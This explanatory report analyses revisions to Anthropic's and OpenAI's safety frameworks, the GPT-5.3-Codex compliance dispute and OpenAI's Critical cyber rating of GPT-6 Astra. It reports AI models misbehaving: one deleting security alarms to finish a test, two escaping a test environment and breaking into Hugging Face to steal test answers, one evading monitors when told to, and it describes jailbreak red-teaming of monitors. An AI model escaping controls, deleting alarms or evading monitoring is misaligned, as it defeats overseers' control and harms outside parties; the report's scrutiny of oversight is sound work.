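Williams and Freund viewed the new policy rather negatively at first but more positively as they studied it. They compared three choices. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

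The objection to using the exception also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that its rivals' models are just as dangerous, and it has the same incentive to understate the difference. The new approval and reporting rules make that argument more visible but do not remove that incentive.

Williams and Freund also listed several drawbacks. A pause would have been a believable warning that might have led governments to act, whereas a report that admits high risk while defending a release would attract much less attention. Other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken their own without adding transparency. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* reports that Chris Painter, METR's director, raised a related worry in TIME. Without fixed thresholds, he feared a "frog-boiling"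 effect in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Anthropic could have filled some of the gaps without falling far behind a rival. Williams and Freund suggested that it could guarantee minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap, or require the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. The argument that a company can't act alone explains why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but not why it left out measures like these.

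### Competition and the Pentagon dispute

There is little evidence that the rewrite and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use were causally linked, although they coincided and Engadget presented them together. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. Thomas says that many staff knew of early discussions in January 2025, more than a year before President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Thomas also says that drafts close to the final text had circulated widely for at least three months. The government wanted to use existing models for every lawful purpose. Dropping a promise about future safeguards did not give it that, and Anthropic was refusing the government's demand in the same month.

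Government pressure does not explain the content of the change, but the dispute could still have affected the final timing, since Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the text only "very recently".

Competition explains the removal of the pause commitment better than a shortage of money does. Anthropic gave up the most expensive duties and kept the ones it already met, as one would expect under commercial pressure. Kaplan and the policy itself both cite rivals as a central reason. There is no sign that the old rule was blocking a finished model, because Opus 4.6 was already on sale. Anthropic made the change when the thresholds were getting closer but had not yet stopped anything. The Larkfield example also predicts pressure at this stage.

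Anthropic may also sincerely believe that pausing alone would achieve nothing. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on a proposal that let developers continue if others would not stop, so he did not invent the idea when it became convenient. Anthropic's first policy contained only a much narrower version of this exception.

A company with this belief should press hard for rules that bind everyone, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Williams and Freund thought that its lobbying fell short of what its argument implied. In October 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked draft bill from the company. The bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not consider it clearly better than nothing. A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic was taking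 towards them.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes, some of which made the rules stricter. Version 3.1, on 2 April, added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where neither promise of delay applied. This does not commit Anthropic to any specific action, but it makes it harder for the company to claim later that the policy left no room for a pause. Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. This partly makes up for the narrow conditions for outside review, because the Trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

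Version 3.3, on 26 May, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model only had to significantly help a well-funded team design and deploy a weapon. It must now be able to replace scarce experts, so that the team would not need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This makes the threshold harder to meet, but it is easier to meet in another respect, because it now covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, whereas the old wording required far more. Commercial pressure is a weak explanation for the change, since crossing this threshold no longer requires anything as expensive as ASL-4.

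Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research twice, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Version 3.4, effective 8 July, covers a hard case in which AI tools are doing a great deal of the research, but progress is slowing for other reasons, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. This reasoning is coherent if the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement. But it means that AI could take over much of Anthropic's research without triggering the outside review or the promises of delay, as long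 as people remained necessary for some of it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The same version reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The change weakens an internal check, because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides something important. In exchange, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. In its October Roadmap, Anthropic also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development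 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Under version 2.2, it would have had to compare those safeguards with a standard attached to each threshold. Now it chooses the safeguards and judges whether they are enough. The current policy requires it to track and report any noteworthy deviation from safeguards described in a Risk Report, but not to pause.

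Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. Mowshowitz had predicted in April that Anthropic would almost always find a reason to continue. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

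## OpenAI's revised framework and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic removed its pause commitment. The new version allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI has since treated models as having High capability in biology and in cybersecurity, and added safeguards both times. But when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, critics accused it of skipping one of the safeguards its framework required.

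### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas, called Tracked Categories. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools. It must also be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

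| Category | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
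| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a set score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower research such as a laboratory study. If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it reads a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

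The group cannot stop a launch, because the chief executive or a designee can decide without it. The same person appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms, so a member who kept recommending against launches could be denied reappointment. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### What changed in April 2025

The original framework, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical risk and barred OpenAI from releasing any model above "medium" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The new version has no low or medium grades, and it lets OpenAI release a model graded High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

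This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's grade after safeguards. OpenAI repeated its capability tests on the protected model and could release it if the safeguards brought its grade down to medium. OpenAI now calls that method flawed. It has a point, since a model that refuses to answer test questions looks incapable even if a simple jailbreak would restore the ability. But the old rule at least compared a grade with a fixed limit, while under the new one OpenAI itself judges whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk.

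OpenAI changed the rule shortly before it would have started to restrict releases. In April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, with or without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. So the old rule was not blocking a finished model in those areas. Three months later, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

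OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It had previously tested whether its models could manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It now relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that one had to wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". A safety researcher with no ties to the company thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with weapons.

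OpenAI's reason is that persuasion does not meet its criteria for a Tracked Category, but it introduced those criteria in the same revision. Findings about persuasion can therefore no longer delay a launch under the framework, and usage rules apply only once people are using the model.

OpenAI also moved some dangers into a new group of Research Categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there partly because it can't fully study them without classified information. OpenAI also split its old category of model autonomy, keeping self-improvement as a Tracked Category and making long-range autonomy a Research Category. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

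OpenAI also took on more work by requiring a written report on safeguards as well as one on capabilities, and by studying whether models deliberately underperform in tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" to see an update but objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models with extra training. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

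Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against dropping risks from a framework just as models approach them. Her criticism fits the removal of persuasion better than the rest of the revision, because OpenAI kept biology and cybersecurity, the two areas in which its models were about to reach High.

### The marginal-risk clause

The most disputed addition was a marginal-risk clause, which covers both High and Critical models. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards once it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released such a model without comparable ones. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must also judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Unlike METR's 2023 proposal and Anthropic's old clause,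 OpenAI's clause does not require the company to press for regulation.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Whether the clause would cause such a race depends mostly on the third condition, which requires a company to stay more protective than its rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and Larkfield, which has adopted the clause, scores 90. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 60, Larkfield can go down to 61. A rival with the same clause couldn't respond by going down to 50, because it would have to stay above Larkfield. The condition therefore stops the two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

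It does not protect them from a third company that has promised nothing. If that company releases a comparable model with safeguards at 20, Larkfield and its rival could lower theirs to just above 20. Safeguards would then fall once, towards the level of the least careful capable developer, and fall further if that developer became more careless.

Developers also have no agreed way to compare safeguards. One company may have better filters and another better customer identity checks, and each could honestly consider itself the more protective. Both could then lower their safeguards in turn. OpenAI promises to share information to support its comparison, but it does not need any outsider to agree.

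There is still a good argument for some exception of this kind. If anyone can download an equally capable model and strip out its protections, OpenAI's filters will inconvenience honest customers while barely slowing an attacker. The argument is much weaker when a rival sells access to a model it runs itself. The rival, or a government, could quickly fix that model's safeguards, and the clause does not oblige OpenAI to restore its own if that happens.

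OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause. It would have had to announce this publicly, and the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, where a reader would expect to find it, does not mention it. However, rivals' behaviour can influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. The three conditions do not apply to that step, so a careless rival could make an ordinary safeguard look sufficient without any public announcement.

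### The High rating in biology

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as its first product with High biological capability. The Safety Advisory Group recommended also treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, and OpenAI extended the safeguards to GPT-5-Codex, the programming version. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating the whole GPT-5 series as High in biology.

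The main new safeguard was a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations on the sensitive subject, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block an answer.

OpenAI kept the rating even though the test results were mixed. In results published with GPT-5.3-Codex, all the models tested scored above the median expert (22.1%) on virology troubleshooting but below the median expert (42%) on finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols. A company looking for a reason to remove the safeguards could have cited the second result.

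This trigger fired two months after Anthropic's ASL-3 trigger, and in both cases the developer had safeguards ready and could release the model with them. The rating probably cost OpenAI little revenue, since few of its paying customers need help with dangerous pathogens. A cybersecurity rating was likely to cost more, because the people who need help finding software flaws include many of the programmers OpenAI wants as customers.

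### The High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High capability level in cybersecurity but could not rule it out, so it applied the corresponding safeguards.

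OpenAI based this on three tests of skills it had found in past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on hacking puzzles and did slightly better at exploiting known kinds of flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). The largest gain came in simulated attacks on a computer network, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios against 8 for its predecessor. In one scenario, the model set off too many alarms to finish. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alarms and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this to be possible and fixed the flaw.

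Irregular, an outside security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that the model completed none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model as materially similar to its predecessors and the High rating as a conservative choice. OpenAI therefore chose the more cautious rating when there was real doubt, and Mowshowitz gave it credit for this in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

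The rating imposed some burden on customers. People who often use the model for sensitive security work have to verify their identity, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitors send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic, but in a test made up of difficult cases, only about 24% of the flagged answers were truly risky. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold at the time, and Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI restricted Codex more than Anthropic restricted its competing product. OpenAI thus accepted a burden that its closest rival in coding did not have to accept, which is evidence against a simple version of the dilution argument.

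The safeguards' effectiveness is less clear. Hired attackers spent 1,375 hours on the monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests, plus 14 that worked on most of them. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a single message that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI judged that the hired attackers' findings should not block the launch, because the monitor was only one layer of protection and the company could also detect and ban abusive accounts. Larkfield's rule would have delayed the launch because it requires attackers to try and fail, but OpenAI's looser standard allowed the company to proceed without breaking its framework.

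### The missing misalignment safeguards

The dispute is about a different safeguard. For a model with High cyber capability, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model acting against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research or escaping a restricted test environment. A model that is good at hacking is more likely to succeed at either.

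OpenAI did not claim to have these safeguards in place. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed actions only after the fact and acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in the way an adequate internal safeguard would. It then argued that the requirement did not apply. It wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

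The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also argued OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" and that substitute tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy.

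According to Mowshowitz, Adler investigated and found OpenAI's explanations unconvincing. Mowshowitz considered the passage unambiguous and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also saw no ambiguity in the passage.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The requirement itself contains no autonomy condition, but the column beside it describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A reader could reasonably infer that a model without this capability does not need the safeguard.

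An appendix to the framework weakens that inference. It lists several ways for OpenAI to satisfy the misalignment requirement, including using tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model can't act on its own. OpenAI would have had little reason to include this option if models without autonomy were already exempt. The more natural reading is that the requirement applies to every model with High cyber capability, and that OpenAI can meet it by showing that a model lacks autonomy.

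OpenAI could not prove that either. Ten months after making long-range autonomy a Research Category, it admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for it and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line. The evidence was mixed, as it had been for the High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on a version of TerminalBench, up from 64% for its predecessor, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation watched it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But Irregular's results suggest that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since it kept losing track of its plan in long attacks.

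Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should therefore have treated the model as autonomous until it could show otherwise. OpenAI had taken that approach to cybersecurity in the same launch, adding safeguards it had spent months preparing because it was unsure about the model's hacking ability. It was also unsure about the model's autonomy, but it had no safeguards that met the standard for that risk and decided that none were necessary. Anthropic's decisions about Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern.

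OpenAI also had some warning. It wrote in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected its models' capabilities to keep rising rapidly.

### What compliance would have cost

The requirement covers OpenAI's internal use of the model, so OpenAI could arguably have released GPT-5.3-Codex on time while limiting how its own staff used it. But those limits would have slowed research at a company racing to catch up in coding. OpenAI's engineers used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its launch, and Altman said it was "amazing to watch" how much this sped up the work.

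Commercial pressure is a plausible explanation for the reinterpretation, though nobody has published direct evidence of it. OpenAI had a finished model that the existing wording kept it from using freely, and it announced its narrower reading on launch day without citing new evidence about the risk. Careless drafting could also explain the reinterpretation, and OpenAI was open about both the problem and the weakness of its monitoring. But after finding the ambiguity in its safety rule, OpenAI followed the looser reading when it could have followed the stricter one until it rewrote the rule.

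The possible fine was too small to change this calculation. Mowshowitz expected it to be millions of dollars at most and wrote that he would not delay the model by even a day to avoid it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. He also noted that the law exposes OpenAI to punishment for making a good commitment and honestly disclosing that it had not met it. A vaguer framework would have carried less legal risk for the company.

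### Events since February 2026

No regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model goes on sale.

OpenAI kept applying its High cyber safeguards, and GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model to have them. The company had promised to state the autonomy condition explicitly in a future version of the framework. It had apparently not done so by July 2026, when a Fortune article by Nolan still listed protection against deceptive models in heavy internal use among the duties that come with a High rating.

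Nolan was reporting on a much more serious incident, in which two newer OpenAI models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. They reportedly acted on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that OpenAI could no longer rely on a lack of long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". The incident closely resembled the danger that the disputed requirement addressed, in which a model with strong hacking skills gets past OpenAI's own controls. It also led experts to ask whether OpenAI had reached its Critical threshold. However, it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same abilities in February.

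In August, California opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September it served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Midas Project had meanwhile complained separately that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

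## OpenAI's Astra model and the first Critical rating

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical under its Preparedness Framework. The rating was for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards such a model needed. Astra is therefore the strongest test so far of whether a developer will follow a capability trigger when doing so is expensive. OpenAI paused some training and delayed the model's release, but it never stopped development completely. It released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

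### From the first notice to the release

The slowdown began after the July incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release.

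On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

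On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause and said it was rewriting the framework. Many Astra projects and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, which was training future versions of Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. So OpenAI never publicly held that Astra was Critical but its safeguards were insufficient. It made Astra generally available two days after the announcement.

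### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

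OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes longer trials, in which security experts gave the model a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas. Astra defeated a widely used browser's defences in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some standard protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

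Irregular, the outside company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI still chose the more cautious rating, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex. It could have cited these failures as a reason not to rate Astra Critical, or argued that its own experts' successes, against one browser and one operating system, did not amount to "many" critical systems.

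OpenAI made the larger sacrifice in August, when it treated Astra as possibly Critical on a few days' evidence, before the new safeguards were ready. By September, the formal rating required little sacrifice because the company had already decided that its safeguards were sufficient.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI adopted version 2 of the framework in April 2025. Besides the halt, that version required sufficient safeguards while a Critical model was still in development.

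From 7 August, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. It restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days before announcing that the current version was Critical.

On a lenient reading, OpenAI still complied. The halt applies to models that have reached Critical, and OpenAI did not announce that Astra had done so until 1 September. Before then, Astra was at most "forecasted to reach" Critical. For such a model, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, which OpenAI added, but does not clearly require a halt. On this reading, though, a developer could avoid any halt by postponing the formal finding until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI's finding and safeguards did arrive together, but it ran more tests in August, and there is no evidence that it delayed the finding deliberately.

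The rule is also weak because OpenAI only has to *specify* the standards to end a halt. If Larkfield had made the same promise, it could write a two-page standard and resume training the next day. The duty to have sufficient safeguards during development should prevent this, but the developer decides what is sufficient.

A partial pause may have served the rule's purpose better than a complete halt, because OpenAI could not measure Astra's abilities or test its safeguards without running the model, and it gave priority to moving safety and alignment work onto the more secure systems. But in the posts announcing the slowdown and the rating, OpenAI neither made this argument nor explained how a partial pause satisfied a rule that called for a halt. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it had at least stated its narrower reading of the disputed rule.

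### The missing Critical standard

Version 2 has a detailed appendix on safeguards for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It did not, and the announcement of Astra's rating still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had not promised an update, but one would have let outsiders see the standard before OpenAI finished a model that needed to meet it.

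When version 2 came out, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised a related problem. It judged the new version clearly better than the original, but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally did not say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

OpenAI published parts of a standard in its posts about Astra. On 18 August it listed security requirements, such as isolating risky work so that a single breach would not give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also said that staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. On 1 September it set two goals for its safeguards, which had to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against well-defended systems and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the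 model itself.

These posts don't include a performance standard for the safeguards. Without its other layers of protection, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have accepted 80% or had wanted 99%.

OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient. Its leadership made the decision after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, as it does for High models, so no independent party made the decision despite the more severe rating. The system card includes a public summary of the internal safeguards report, with details useful to attackers left out.

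Outsiders supplied some of the evidence. Four private security firms tried to defeat Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated attacks did find new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. This result is better than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and it nearly satisfies Larkfield's rule that a hired team must try and fail. However, the UK AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not complete some of its tests.

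### The threshold and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has given different accounts of why it slowed down. On 7 August it attributed the new controls to Astra's test results, and mentioned the Hugging Face incident only to say that Astra was not involved. On 18 August it cited both causes in its post but, according to Forlini, told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it wrote that the two-week pause had followed the incident and was meant to secure its training systems.

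The September account fits the timing better. Earlier in the week of 7 August, an OpenAI employee had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The system card gives the same order of events: OpenAI imposed strict controls after the incident, then added more once it looked as if Astra might be Critical.

| What OpenAI did | When | Likely main cause |
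|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | The incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release | After the incident | The incident |
| Required monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | By 18 August | The incident |
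| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August | The threshold |
| Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | From 7 August | The threshold |
| Held back its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber functions | From release | The threshold |

The Critical threshold cannot have required the monitoring rule for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had rated Sol only High. OpenAI also held back the large run while it sought more evidence that its models were well aligned and its safeguards worked. Both the incident and the rating gave it reason to do that, so this decision is harder to attribute to either one.

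The threshold therefore extended and tightened a slowdown that had already started. The incident probably also made the threshold easier to enforce. OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems when Astra's results arrived, so it would have done some of the work of complying anyway. It was also under political pressure. American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Representative Lieu's office. A few weeks after its models had broken into another company, OpenAI would have struggled to defend a finding that Astra was safely below the threshold. Without the incident and the political pressure, the threshold might have had less effect.

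### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a total. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI also never said when it would otherwise have released Astra, so the 27 days between notice and release are only a rough guide to the delay. Later, after GPT-6.2 was poorly received, OpenAI's revenue fell short by about $1 billion a month. If delaying a model loses about as much revenue per month as releasing a disappointing one, a 27-day delay would have cost around $900 million. The real figure could be much lower, since customers could keep using OpenAI's older models.

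OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored model uses to produce its outputs (inference). The 20% does not apply to the computing that training uses to update the model. If inference took up half of a training run's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. Constantin (2026) therefore overstates the figure in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* by describing it as "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra when the model uses tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

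The investigation of the July incident was much cheaper. Experts told Fortune that its computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, less than three hours of revenue at OpenAI's late-2026 rate.

OpenAI initially offered Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the restrictions would also keep some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own weaknesses. In one OpenAI test, Astra had to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited. It completed 92% of tasks with Daybreak Blue access and 2.4% without it.

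Ordinary customers lost little they already had, because without special access GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 5% of the same tasks. OpenAI mainly gave up new sales, perhaps only temporarily. Its *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work, on 5 November.

All customers faced some inconvenience. OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. ChatGPT and Codex users could review a flagged action and continue, but flagged tasks run through OpenAI's API would stop.

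### The risks OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI acknowledged at release that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. It also warned that monitors might miss harmful behaviour or react too late. These problems weakened one of the main safeguards OpenAI was relying on to control a Critical model.

OpenAI responded that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident and ran it without production safeguards. Sol tried to get into systems outside its assigned task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

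These results are encouraging, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limits, adding that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the warning, though it would have been more useful before the launch.

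### Praise and criticism

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes her arguing that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and that this need not mean a fixed delay.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also considered it a legitimate effort. He thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment. If Freedman is right, a developer that ignores a trigger risks losing staff. He added that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

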